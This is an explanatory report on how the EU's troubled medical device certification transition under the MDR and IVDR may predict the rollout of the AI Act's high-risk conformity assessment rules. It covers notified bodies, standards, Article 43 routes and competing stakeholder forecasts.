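# What the EU medical device transition predicts for certifying high-risk AI

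## How EU product certification works under the two laws

In the European Union, a firm may sell a medical device or a high-risk AI system only after someone has checked it against a list of legal requirements. In some cases the firm may do this itself, but in others an outside body must. The requirements for devices are in two regulations adopted in 2017. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers devices from sticking plasters to pacemakers, as well as some software. The In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Device Regulation (IVDR) covers tests on samples, such as pregnancy tests and HIV blood tests. The requirements for AI are in the AI Act of 2024. Its high-risk category covers uses that can seriously endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software that sorts job applications or AI that serves as a safety component in robot-assisted surgery.

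The device regulations and the AI Act follow the same legal template, and the device regulations came first. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) recounts that firms struggled with the stricter requirements, certifiers lacked capacity, and the EU extended the transition periods several times to keep products from disappearing. The transition affected a European device market that was worth about €170 billion in 2025 and employed more than 930,000 people. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply, and the EU has already postponed them once. The device transition is therefore the closest precedent Europe has for certifying AI, and how much it can predict depends first on how many procedures and institutions the two regimes share.

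### A template for product law

EU product law used to put technical detail into the legislation itself, which produced some 700 directives on industrial products. Lawmakers later turned to the "New Approach", in which the law states what a product must achieve and standards supply the detail. According to the European Commission's official handbook, *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022*, about 27 directives of this kind were enough to open entire industrial sectors to free movement within the EU. In 2008 the European Parliament and the Council combined the parts of this system into the New Legislative Framework.

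Half of the package is a regulation that applies directly. The other half, Decision No 768/2008/EC, is a set of model clauses covering definitions, duties for manufacturers and importers, criteria for certifying bodies, and assessment procedures. These clauses become binding only when lawmakers write them into a particular law, which the EU institutions have promised to do as systematically as possible. Toys, lifts, pressure equipment and radio equipment are all covered by laws of this kind. The preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the MDR, aligns device rules with the framework "where appropriate", and the AI Act uses the same vocabulary and similar procedures.

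A law of this type goes out of date slowly, because engineers can revise a standard without a vote in Parliament. But it is mostly a list of goals until the standards, the assessors and the supervising authorities exist.

### From legal requirement to CE marking

Software that its maker intends for a medical purpose counts as a device, so a firm whose software looks for tumours on scans starts with the MDR's "general safety and performance requirements". If the software uses AI and needs an outside assessment as a device, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will also apply. These deal with dangers specific to AI. The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that amended the AI Act, lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, attacks by third parties and a lack of transparency. Both the MDR and the AI Act phrase their requirements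 broadly. The AI Act, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure for any use.

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn such words into methods and thresholds. The Commission asks the European standardisation organisations, which for AI are CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard, and then cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From that point, if a firm follows the standard, authorities presume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers. This is called a "presumption of conformity". *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, notes that codes of practice don't carry this benefit. Where harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission can adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications.

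Following a standard is voluntary. The tumour-software firm may instead present its own evidence that the software's accuracy is appropriate, but it then has to justify its choice of tests and thresholds itself, and whoever assesses the product has to judge them without an agreed standard to compare them against.

The firm also has to produce technical documentation, a file that describes the product and sets out the evidence that it complies. Article 11 of the AI Act, as reproduced from the Official Journal on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, requires the file to be clear and complete enough for authorities and notified bodies to assess the system from it. The firm must also have a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for controlling design, testing, production and monitoring. These procedures are meant to keep later units and software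 updates consistent with the product described in the file. The MDR requires such a system from every manufacturer, in proportion to the device's type and risk class. The AI Act requires one from every provider of a high-risk system, meaning the firm that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name.

The firm then undergoes conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that its product meets the requirements. For each law, EU lawmakers choose from a standard set of these procedures. In the lightest, called internal control, the firm does the assessment itself. In the heaviest, an outside body examines the design and audits the whole quality management system. Because inspecting every mass-produced item would be inefficient, the heavier procedures focus on the firm's methods. Makers of medium- and high-risk devices need an outside body,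 as do makers of some low-risk devices. Under Article 43 of the AI Act (SpringLex, 2024), providers use internal control for most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring.

The outside body is a notified body, an independent organisation, public or private, that issues certificates under EU law. It is not part of the state, and the firm generally chooses and pays it, so it matters a great deal who supervises it. A member state gives it its powers through designation, which authorises it to certify a particular range of products under a particular law. A notifying authority in that state checks the body's competence, notifies the Commission and the other member states (hence the name), and continues to monitor the body.

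Designation under one law generally does not allow a body to assess products under another. Designation under the AI Act covers only named types of AI system, so a body with decades of experience in pacemakers cannot assess a facial recognition system until an authority has designated it for that purpose. In 2026 the European Union drew up a list of codes for these types, sorted by product, biometric use and underlying technology.

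After a successful assessment, the firm signs an EU declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on its product. For AI, according to the compliance guide *EU AI Act conformity assessment*, the provider keeps the declaration for ten years, the number of any notified body involved goes next to the marking, and the provider may have to enter the system in an EU database before selling it. Under the MDR, member states may not obstruct devices that comply with its requirements. A certificate from one notified body therefore gives a product access to the whole EU market, so a lax body can let a bad product into every member state.

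In the last stage, after the product goes on sale, both laws require the firm to monitor how it performs and report serious incidents. Under the AI Act, the monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so the firm has to prepare it before the first sale. Public market surveillance authorities run their own checks and can order a product off the market. For AI, these authorities are mostly national, but the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, has sole charge of some systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model.

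### Which link waits for which

The European Commission's handbook describes these parts as a "quality chain". A product's quality depends on how the firm makes it, which often depends on testing, and testing depends on the assessment procedures. Those procedures depend on the bodies that carry them out, and those bodies depend on the authorities that vet them. The entire system depends on market surveillance. The Commission warns that if one element is weak or missing, the effectiveness of the whole chain is at stake.

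The dependencies that the Commission linked to quality also determine the order of the steps. A member state has to set up and staff a notifying authority before anyone can vet applicants to become notified bodies. The authority has to designate those bodies before they can accept work, and the bodies have to find assessors who understand the product. Only then can a firm submit its file and wait for review. Meanwhile, the Commission has to request standards, committees have to draft and agree them, and the Commission has to cite them before firms can adapt their documentation and procedures. A firm that wants a certificate under settled rules needs both the notified bodies and the standards to be ready.

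The harm a delay does depends on what is delayed. If a product needs a notified body and none has the right designation, the firm cannot sell it, however good it is. A missing standard is less serious because the firm may still go ahead, though at greater cost and with less certainty about the result.

Late standards can also lengthen the queue for notified bodies. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. The amended AI Act keeps this option for products that contain high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the AI requirements. Where these do not exist, the manufacturer must use a notified body.

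Firms must comply by the dates set in the legislation, but they depend on earlier steps that they cannot carry out themselves, such as writing harmonised standards and designating notified bodies. When those steps run late, firms have less time to prepare, because the compliance date stays the same unless lawmakers amend the law, as they have done for both regimes. Member states and the Commission also have deadlines, but unlike firms, they don't lose sales if they miss them.

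### Why the EU rewrote its device rules

The EU used CE markings and notified bodies for medical devices long before 2017, under three directives from the 1990s. By late 2011, the press and politicians were attacking those directives over Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. For several years PIP had filled implants with industrial silicone, although its notified body had approved a product with medical-grade silicone. The implants harmed thousands of women around the world. PIP had approval from a body with the power to grant it, but that approval guaranteed very little about how PIP made the implants afterwards.

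Certain metal-on-metal hip replacements and surgical meshes also proved unsafe, and those cases were harder than PIP to blame on one firm's deception. In its evaluation, the European Commission traces the safety problems to several weaknesses in the system. Manufacturers had collected too little clinical data for some devices and reported too little after sale. Scientific experts were not involved enough, member states coordinated poorly on safety, and nobody supervised the notified bodies closely enough.

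Supervision was uneven as well as weak. The directives were imprecise about how authorities should designate and monitor notified bodies, and they were applied by 32 countries (the EU's members, the four countries of the European Free Trade Association and Türkiye). National authorities and manufacturers reported major differences between notified bodies, which the bodies themselves acknowledged, especially in how deeply they examined clinical evidence and how they used unannounced inspections. As a result, patients got uneven protection and manufacturers competed on unequal terms, since those with demanding assessors had to do more work than rivals with lenient ones.

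An advantage of the old system was that European patients could get some innovative devices several years before American patients, though the Commission adds that this sometimes meant thin evidence before sale and withdrawals later. This history helps in interpreting complaints about the MDR, because part of what firms lost after 2017 was the easy market entry that the scandals had discredited.

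The Commission did not conclude from the findings that the system was fundamentally flawed, and lawmakers kept the chain but tightened most of its links. They required stricter clinical evidence, stronger oversight of notified bodies, legally binding surveillance after sale, unique codes to trace each device, and a European database, EUDAMED, partly open to the public. The changes placed a heavier burden on most of those involved and required more resources for coordination. They also meant that manufacturers, notified bodies and authorities all had to adapt during the same years, each relying on the others to be ready.

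The MDR and IVDR entered into force in May 2017. The MDR has applied since May 2021, a year later than planned because of the pandemic, and the IVDR since May 2022. Legacy devices, which were already approved under the old directives, are still in transition. Their final deadlines fall between the end of 2027 and the end of 2029, depending on the law and the risk class.

### Two kinds of high-risk AI

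The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It defines two kinds of high-risk system, each named after the annex that lists it.

Annex I systems are high-risk because of the product they belong to. The annex lists EU product laws, and an AI system qualifies if it is a product under one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires a third-party assessment of the product. The 2026 amendment narrowed "safety component" to exclude AI that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The MDR and IVDR are both on the list, so the tumour software is subject to both medical device law and the AI Act. For some other products, including machinery since the amendment, the AI requirements will come through the sector's own legislation.

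Annex III systems are high-risk because of what people use them for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification as examples. Earlier product law did not cover much of this software, so many of its providers have probably never drawn up a declaration of conformity or dealt with a CE marking. Medical device firms already know these procedures. If a system falls under both Annex I and Annex III, the provider follows the assessment procedure of the product law.

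Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the current dates for the high-risk rules and entered into force on 27 July. The rules will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028, later than first planned because standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules on notifying authorities and notified bodies have applied since 2 August 2025, so on paper member states have more than two years to prepare before firms must comply.

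The rules for AI systems already on the market are more lenient than those for legacy medical devices. A device maker with a certificate under the old directives must obtain a new one before the transition ends to keep selling a device that needs one. An AI system that reaches the market before the relevant date stays outside the high-risk rules until its provider significantly changes its design. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The AI regime therefore starts without the large backlog of existing products that device certifiers had to work through, but the exemption may not last long for a product under active development because software changes often.

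| | MDR and IVDR | AI Act, high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A working internal market for devices, with a high level of health protection for patients and users | A working internal market and wider use of trustworthy AI, with a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Who undergoes assessment | Manufacturers, for their medical devices and in vitro diagnostics | Providers, for AI in regulated products (Annex I) and AI for sensitive uses (Annex III) |
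| Who assesses | A notified body for medium- and high-risk devices; the manufacturer for most low-risk ones | The provider for most Annex III uses; for Annex I systems, whoever assesses the product under its own law |
| Start dates | In force May 2017; MDR applies from May 2021, IVDR from May 2022 | In force August 2024; high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) and 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |

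## Four forecasts for high-risk AI

Forecasts of how the AI Act's high-risk rules will fare fall roughly into four groups. Some lawyers and certifiers expect a repeat of the medical device transition. The text of the Act supports a milder forecast, because most providers will assess their own systems and existing systems are largely exempt. Critics of the requirements think the rules themselves are the main problem, so extra time will only postpone the trouble. Consumer and rights groups worry more about people left unprotected during the wait. The forecasts overlap in places, and most of the forecasters have something to gain.

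### A repeat of the device transition

Bristows, a London law firm with a specialist life sciences team, expects the AI Act to repeat five mistakes from the rollout of the MDR and IVDR. Its article is undated but advertises the firm's 2024 Tech Summit. The firm thinks the two regulations improved the law, and it blames the disruption on how the EU introduced them. It says the timetables were unrealistic and notified bodies lacked capacity, especially for software and in vitro diagnostics. Guidance came late, and some of it was so ambiguous that it caused further difficulties. Member states and notified bodies interpreted the rules differently, and the EU was too optimistic about how fast it could build its device database.

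As evidence, the firm pointed to a "disastrous shortage" of competence and capacity at notified bodies, an almost complete lack of guidance, and the many countries that had not yet appointed an authority. It said the transition could go worse for AI than for devices because the AI Act also places duties on organisations that deploy AI and on some component suppliers. More firms therefore have to comply, and all of them have to learn new concepts such as bias management. Bristows also warned that the laws may contradict each other, since running a clinical study authorised under the MDR might be an offence under the AI Act.

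Parts of Bristows' forecast are out of date because the EU has since moved the deadlines. The firm offered no evidence that the AI database would be late, and it sells advice on these rules, so it has a reason to make compliance sound hard. But its account of the problems in the device transition holds up fairly well, since the European Commission also found slow guidance, scarce notified bodies, inconsistent interpretation and a late database.

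Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, made a newer version of the forecast in response to Parliament and the Council's deal on the Digital Omnibus. Its argument is mostly about timing. The deal left the MDR and IVDR on the list of laws whose products must meet the AI Act's requirements directly, so bodies that already certify devices may need a new designation for AI. Authorities can't start on designations until the EU and the member states have adopted implementing acts, which Team-NB thinks could happen in early 2027 if legislators move quickly. That would leave about a year and a half for authorities to designate the bodies, and for the bodies to assess the products, before the compliance deadline of 2 August 2028.

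Team-NB complains that legislators left almost two years largely unused and then extended the deadline by only one year. It expects late standards to make each assessment more complicated, countries to handle designation differently, and work to pile up as the deadline approaches. It predicts "a failed implementation of the AI Act for medical devices and IVDs" if policy doesn't change.

Team-NB's members have direct experience of this process, so their calendar is worth taking seriously. They would also benefit from easier designation, because new designations take time and money and they sell the assessments. The Commission found that notified bodies' revenues rose under the stricter device rules because they charged higher fees.

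Team-NB predicts trouble only for medical AI. Its timeline does not apply to companies that sell software for sorting job applications, because they do not need certification from a notified body.

### Why the trouble could be milder

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) maps which procedure applies to which kind of high-risk system. In seven of the eight areas of use listed in Annex III, including education, employment and law enforcement, the provider must use internal control. In the eighth, biometrics, a provider generally needs a notified body unless it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. A shortage of notified bodies therefore cannot delay a product for most Annex III providers.

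Some systems used in these areas avoid assessment. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts a system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. The provider decides whether a system qualifies. The exemption for existing systems also spares providers the backlog that device makers faced.

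Late standards may also matter less than people assume. Laura Caroli, who worked on the AI Act at the European Parliament, argues in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that standards are important for a smooth start, but that the Act can legally apply without them because providers can show compliance in other ways. The Act does legally require an enforcement structure in each member state, and these were not fully in place when she wrote. She therefore considers the member states' delays a bigger factor than the missing standards.

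Together these points suggest that the Annex III rules could start with fairly little disruption. Providers would write their own documentation, somewhat unsure whether it was good enough, and keep selling. Enforcement would be patchy at first, but few useful products would leave the market for lack of a certificate.

This conclusion goes further than either source. Caroli was explaining what the Act needs in order to apply. Jacobs and colleagues criticize the Act for borrowing so much from other product laws that its risk classes neglect dangers specific to AI. They write in their own names but work at Germany's national accreditation body, which checks the competence of assessors and so has a professional interest in who does the assessing. The milder forecast suits anyone who wants to defend the Act as workable, and providers who would rather assess their own systems.

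Its main weakness is that firms that assess themselves still have to build a quality management system and produce evidence, even though they don't have to wait for a notified body. Some of these firms have never used a CE marking, and there may be no agreed standard for them to follow. If few problems are reported at first, that might also just be because nobody is checking.

### Faults in the rules themselves

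Device manufacturers have a different complaint. MedTech Europe's *MDR/IVDR simplification proposal provides a more proportionate approach to life cycle oversight* (2026), a paper by the industry's European trade association, says that the two regulations have strengthened patient safety but that they have created a system that is unpredictable, inefficient and heavy on paperwork. It links these problems to fewer available devices and weaker competitiveness. Much of the burden it describes is permanent. Notified bodies recertify devices on a fixed cycle and routinely sample technical files, even for low-risk products with a good record. A longer transition would have given firms more time to prepare for these duties but would not have removed them.

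The association's most interesting evidence is about safety. Citing the Commission's evaluation, it reports that serious incident reports rose by more than 20% while corrective actions rose by only 1%, and it takes this as a sign that much of the extra reporting is redundant. This inference is shaky because manufacturers also report potential incidents, so the rise may consist partly of events they would once have missed or kept to themselves, and because an authority can learn from a report that leads to no recall. The Commission viewed monitoring after sale more favourably than any other part of the device rules.

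MedTech Europe's members would benefit from the lighter oversight that the paper supports. The paper is also only about devices. Anyone applying its argument to AI has to show that the AI Act's requirements would cause trouble no matter how much time firms had to prepare.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo published *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* in Verfassungsblog on 1 September 2026, five weeks after the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect. She doesn't discuss the MDR, but she argues that the AI Act's problems lie mostly in its design, which new dates don't change. For example, CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to apply across sectors as different as healthcare, policing and education, and Raposo thinks a standard that works in one may be close to meaningless in another.

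She also doubts the promise that one notified body can assess a product under both the AI Act and its own product law. She argues that this helps in theory, but will help in practice only if enough bodies have the competence and designations for both. She has similar doubts about regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test AI under an authority's supervision. A firm that follows the agreed plan in good faith is safe from administrative fines, but it remains liable for any harm it causes and gets little else in return for the scrutiny. She says the postponement "gives everyone more time to remain uncertain", and that uncertainty favours companies with plenty of lawyers and money.

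Raposo has no obvious financial stake, though she had criticised the Act on similar grounds before. Some of the problems she attributes to design look like timing problems, which weakens her argument. The Omnibus gave Annex III providers sixteen extra months. If CEN and CENELEC finish a usable standard in that time, providers who were waiting for it will be better off, and authorities can also use the time to designate more notified bodies. Extra time won't fix a conflict between two laws or a standard that is too general to use in a hospital. The strength of her case depends on how much of the trouble comes from faults like these.

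### The people left unprotected

Consumer and digital rights groups opposed a delay before the Commission had proposed one. Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify* reports that 43 associations asked the Commission on 9 July 2025 not to delay or reopen the Act. EDRi is a network of digital rights groups, and BEUC represents more than 40 national consumer organisations.

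The Council adopted the Omnibus on 29 June 2026. According to BEUC's *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026), companies that use AI for hiring, credit scoring or insurance now have until December 2027, rather than August 2026, to meet the high-risk rules. Until then, people will apply for jobs and loans through these systems without the protections they had been led to expect.

Part of the loss may continue after the delay ends. Systems already on the market when the rules start are largely exempt, so a later start date extends this exemption to systems that providers launch in the extra months, as *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) explains. The opinion comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. Both bodies had already objected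 to the exemption in 2021.

Their opinion on the delay was less absolute than the campaigners'. They accepted that some of the reasons for it were objective and partly outside the Commission's control. They asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original dates for certain duties, such as transparency, and otherwise to keep the delay as short as possible. They also doubted that a movable deadline was compatible with legal certainty. The Commission had proposed to start the rules six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and by a final date at the latest. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead.

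Under the original Act, a provider that decides its Annex III system isn't high-risk still has to enter it in a public database. The Commission wanted to drop this duty. The EDPB and EDPS also objected to this change, warning that it would tempt providers to claim the exemption without good reason. BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds that registration adds little work for providers, because they have to document their reasoning anyway. These groups therefore expect providers to abuse the same exemption that makes the milder forecast plausible.

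BEUC also complained that the Commission had proposed the changes without clear evidence or an impact assessment, and that dominant technology companies from outside Europe would benefit most. In November 2025 its director general, Agustín Reyna, called the proposal "deregulation almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech" (Euronews, 2025). CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the delay and asked for bolder changes. That is consistent with Reyna's claim, but it doesn't show that smaller firms gain nothing.

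AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* argues that, instead of seeking a delay, the Commission should have supported the original law with guidance, resources, strong enforcement and timely work on standards. Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, which many other groups signed, warns that the changes undermine fundamental rights protections for high-risk medical AI.

In September 2025 the European Patients' Forum and three associations of hospitals and health professionals wrote to the Commission that the device regulations' objectives were still valid and that patients' interests should guide any changes. Unsafe devices can harm patients, but patients also suffer when devices disappear, especially children and people with rare diseases. A job applicant, by contrast, loses little if a CV-sorting tool comes to market a year late.

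The campaigners' argument seems stronger for AI in hiring than for AI in medicine. When the EU extended the device transition, legacy devices at least had approval under the old directives. Much of the software in Annex III has never had a comparable check, although general laws such as data protection rules apply to it. But the campaigners can't easily show how much protection people would have had if the rules had started on time. In a country with no working authority, they might have had very little.

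These groups have interests of their own. Consumer organisations can bring collective lawsuits, and BEUC notes that the public register would help with these. The EU also funds part of BEUC's work. The data protection authorities want a larger role. Anu Talus, the EDPB's chair, said in the press release on their opinion that these authorities "must maintain a central role" wherever personal data is involved (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

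### The Commission's evaluation of the device rules

Several sides of this argument can find support in the Commission's evaluation of the MDR and IVDR. EU law required an evaluation by May 2027, but the Commission started in 2024 because the transition was in difficulty. It published the results on 16 December 2025, along with a proposal to simplify both regulations. The evaluation covers April 2017, when the EU adopted the regulations, to the end of 2024, with some later data. The Commission assessed whether the regulations were effective, efficient, coherent and still relevant, and whether acting at EU level added anything.

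Much of the evidence came from interested parties. The European Commission surveyed businesses, notified bodies, national authorities and the European Medicines Agency. It ran a public consultation and an open call for evidence from December 2024 to March 2025, and held one workshop with manufacturers and another with health professionals, patients and users. It also drew on position papers, official documents and studies by two consultancies, Ernst & Young and Technopolis. The Commission treated a finding as robust only if at least two independent sources supported it. This rule is sensible, but it provides less assurance if the same companies answered the survey, responded to the consultation and sent in a position paper.

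In one count of 324 respondents to the call for evidence, 154 were companies or business associations, three were patient organisations and one was a consumer organisation. The Commission acknowledges that participation was voluntary and that dissatisfied people may have been more likely to take part.

Officials scored each area on a five-point scale, from a strong negative impact to a strong positive one. They didn't use a formula to turn survey percentages into scores, but weighed the figures and comments together and gave short reasons. Four of the five areas under effectiveness scored negative:

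- legal certainty, transparency and trust
- notified bodies, conformity assessment and clinical evidence
- the functioning of the market
- simplification

The fifth, which covers monitoring and enforcement after sale, scored positive. Everything outside effectiveness scored neutral, but a neutral score can hide large opposing effects. Manufacturers, for example, scored neutral on efficiency because officials weighed "strong negative" costs against positive benefits.

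A bigger problem is the lack of a proper baseline. The Commission has no systematic data on costs and burdens from before 2017, and most of its figures date from 2006 to 2012. It also lacks complete counts of devices on the market, certificates and safety incidents. It couldn't estimate what would have happened under the old directives, and the pandemic arrived in the middle of the transition. The evaluation is therefore better evidence of what people found difficult than of how much difference the regulations made.

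The Commission rates its own evidence as moderately to highly reliable. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews the quality of some evaluations but did not select this one. The Commission was also judging a law it had proposed, while preparing a new proposal that the findings would be used to justify.

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025) describes a more robust framework for safe devices that does not always achieve its objectives. Patients benefit from stronger safety requirements and oversight, but compliance costs are disproportionate and fall most heavily on small firms and makers of niche devices. The full evaluation found that extending the transition brought temporary relief but had limited effect on the underlying problems. It also reports no major safety crisis since the regulations came in, which is encouraging but limited evidence, because most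 devices on the market were still legacy devices.

Bristows and Team-NB can cite the findings on slow guidance and scarce notified bodies, MedTech Europe can cite the costs, and patient groups can cite the safety gains. The evaluation cannot show how much of the trouble came from the requirements and how much from the way the EU introduced them, because both changed at once. But the Commission reports that most stakeholders expect costs to stay high after the transition. That gives critics of the requirements some support, though it comes largely from people who want lighter requirements.

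### Where the forecasts part

The first disagreement is over how many AI systems will need an outside assessor and how many will be entirely exempt from the rules. If few need one, Team-NB could be right about medical devices and the rules could still take effect with little disruption elsewhere. The milder forecast becomes less plausible if missing standards push more providers towards notified bodies, or if frequent updates bring exempt systems under the rules.

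Team-NB expects late standards to make assessments harder, whereas Caroli thinks the Act can apply without them. Raposo doubts that even finished standards will be much use across such different sectors. Device makers have already had to work with few harmonised standards, so their experience provides some evidence about who is right.

The capacity of notified bodies depends partly on how quickly authorities designate them. Team-NB thinks authorities are starting too late to designate enough in time. Raposo doubts that enough bodies will ever have the right competence and designations for both AI and the product in question. If too few people understand both, faster designation won't solve the shortage.

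Most sides claim to speak for small firms. MedTech Europe and Raposo say that complicated rules favour large companies. BEUC accepts some relief for small firms but opposes extending it to companies with up to 750 employees. It argues that a mid-sized company can afford compliance staff and that its hiring tool can affect very many people.

Each group's proposed remedy follows from its diagnosis of the problem. Team-NB wants authorities to proceed with designation, MedTech Europe wants lighter procedures for devices, and Raposo wants lawmakers to fix the content of the AI Act. BEUC's *Next steps AI Omnibus* (2026) opposed both the delay and the longer grace period for existing systems, while AlgorithmWatch would have put the effort into implementation. The EU has already postponed its device deadlines several times and is now trying to simplify the procedures, so at least some of these proposals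 can be checked against its experience with devices.

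## How much high-risk AI needs an outside assessor

Most Annex III providers assess their own systems, so a shortage of notified bodies can delay only some high-risk AI. A queue like the one in the medical device transition could form for AI in certain regulated products, above all medical devices, and for some biometric systems. These are few kinds of use, but they include most diagnostic software, and patients can be hurt when a diagnostic product is unavailable.

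### The routes in Article 43

Article 43 assigns each high-risk system to a procedure according to the reason it counts as high-risk.

| Why the system is high-risk | Examples | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8 | Hiring, exam scoring, credit scoring | The provider |
| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics) | Remote face recognition, emotion recognition | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications and chooses to assess itself |
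| Annex I, Section A | Medical devices, toys, lifts | Whoever assesses the product under its own law |
| Annex I, Section B | Machinery, vehicles, aircraft | Sector law decides, and Article 43 does not apply |

The European Commission may extend notified-body assessment to hiring, credit scoring and the other Annex III areas where providers now assess themselves, according to its *Article 43* page. It must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. A shortage of assessors would therefore be a reason to keep self-assessment, even if it were working badly.

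The number of systems that follow each route is harder to establish. Jacobs and colleagues matched procedures to categories of product, but a category such as toys might contain a handful of AI systems or thousands. The EU's public database should eventually give some idea of the numbers for Annex III. It will include systems whose providers claim the exemption for low-risk uses, because lawmakers rejected the Commission's plan to stop requiring their registration. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* shows that lawmakers only reduced the information providers have to enter. But providers don't have to register a system just because it falls under Annex I, so the database will mostly count systems that don't need a notified body and miss most of those that do.

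### A CV-screening tool

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lists AI that analyses and filters job applications among its high-risk uses. A program that only converts CVs into a common format might qualify for the exemption for narrow procedural tasks, but one that ranks applicants almost certainly would not, because the exemption never covers systems that profile people.

The provider of the ranking tool has to use internal control, the procedure in Annex VI of the EU's AI Act. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, then examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the tool complies. It also confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match that documentation. If all of this is in order, it signs the declaration of conformity and starts selling the tool.

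No outside body has to see the file before the first sale. Jacobs and colleagues add that the provider has to do this check only once, whereas a notified body would return to audit the quality management system. A cautious provider of a hiring tool can bring in a consultant but can't get an AI Act certificate, because notified bodies have no role in this procedure.

A company with a CV tool could still miss its launch date because it lacks staff who can test for bias or write the documentation. The rules would have caused that delay, but more notified bodies wouldn't shorten it.

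### A remote face recognition system

The high-risk list includes three biometric uses: remote biometric identification, emotion recognition, and sorting people by sensitive characteristics. Remote biometric identification includes software that compares faces on security cameras with a list of wanted people, but not systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as the face check that unlocks a phone.

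The firm has to use a notified body until there are harmonised standards or common specifications that it can apply in full. If the Commission cites a standard with a restriction, the notified body needs to examine only the restricted part.

The customer also affects who does the assessment. A firm selling to a private company can pick any notified body with the right designation. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for an EU institution, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body instead (for EU institutions, this is the European Data Protection Supervisor). A queue to assess police face recognition systems would therefore form at a public authority, which also has to supervise the same systems after sale, and hiring more assessors at private certifiers would not shorten it.

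The Commission's AI Office is responsible for any outside assessment before sale in most cases where the provider built the system on its own general-purpose model, or where the system is part of a very large online platform. But the amended Act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, requires the Commission to give the work to notified bodies, which the provider pays directly, so this arrangement doesn't add any assessors.

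### Software that reads X-rays

The third system marks suspected fractures and tumours on X-rays for a radiologist to check. The software is itself a medical device, so under Article 6(1) it is high-risk if the MDR requires a third party to assess it. Whether it does depends on the software's class, which Rule 11 usually determines.

Rule 11 is one of the classification rules in an annex to the MDR. It starts from what could happen if a decision based on the software turned out to be wrong:

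- Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default.
- If such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, or a surgical intervention, the software is in class IIb.
- If it could cause death or irreversible harm, the software is in class III.

Software that monitors bodily processes is in class IIa, or class IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

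A manufacturer can usually certify class I software itself, but the higher classes need a notified body. The X-ray software informs diagnosis, so it can't be lower than class IIa, and the risk of missing a tumour could put it in class III. Under the old directives, much software of this kind was in class I. Rule 11 therefore required many software firms to use a notified body for the first time, years before the AI Act existed.

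The AI Act then built on that classification, as *MDCG 2025-6* explains. MDCG (2025), the group in which national device authorities coordinate, issued this FAQ jointly with the AI Act's board. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the Act doesn't change a product's existing risk class. For example, a simple wellness app in class I does not move up a class just because its maker adds machine learning.

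This arrangement also carries the MDR's exceptions into the AI Act. Jacobs and colleagues point to custom-made devices, most of which don't need a notified body even when a comparable mass-produced device would. Their example is custom-made software that informs decisions on which a patient's life may depend. The AI Act doesn't treat this software as a high-risk product because no third party has to assess it. They call this a failure of legislative design and want lawmakers to fix it urgently. The gap may affect few products today but will matter more if hospitals start ordering AI tailored to individual patients.

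For the ordinary X-ray product, one notified body can examine the medical and AI requirements together. Existing device bodies can do this temporarily if authorities have already checked certain aspects of their competence. The AI part of this assessment grew in 2026. Under the original Act, the body had to examine the technical documentation but did not always have to audit the quality management system. The Commission proposed adding the audit but dropping the provision on technical documentation. Jacobs and colleagues objected that some products could then pass without anyone testing the AI itself. The final law requires both the documentation check and the audit, along with continued surveillance of the quality management system.

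That gives better protection, especially when software's behaviour can drift after sale. Moving most of Annex III to self-assessment limits the number of files that outside bodies must assess, but each medical AI file will take them longer than a device file alone.

### AI inside other products

In most other Annex I products, much of the AI is not a safety component. The Commission's draft guidelines give the example of a connected toy that recommends music. The music software has no safety function, and nobody gets hurt if it fails. But software that controls lift doors is a safety component, even if its maker designed it to save time, because a malfunction could injure someone.

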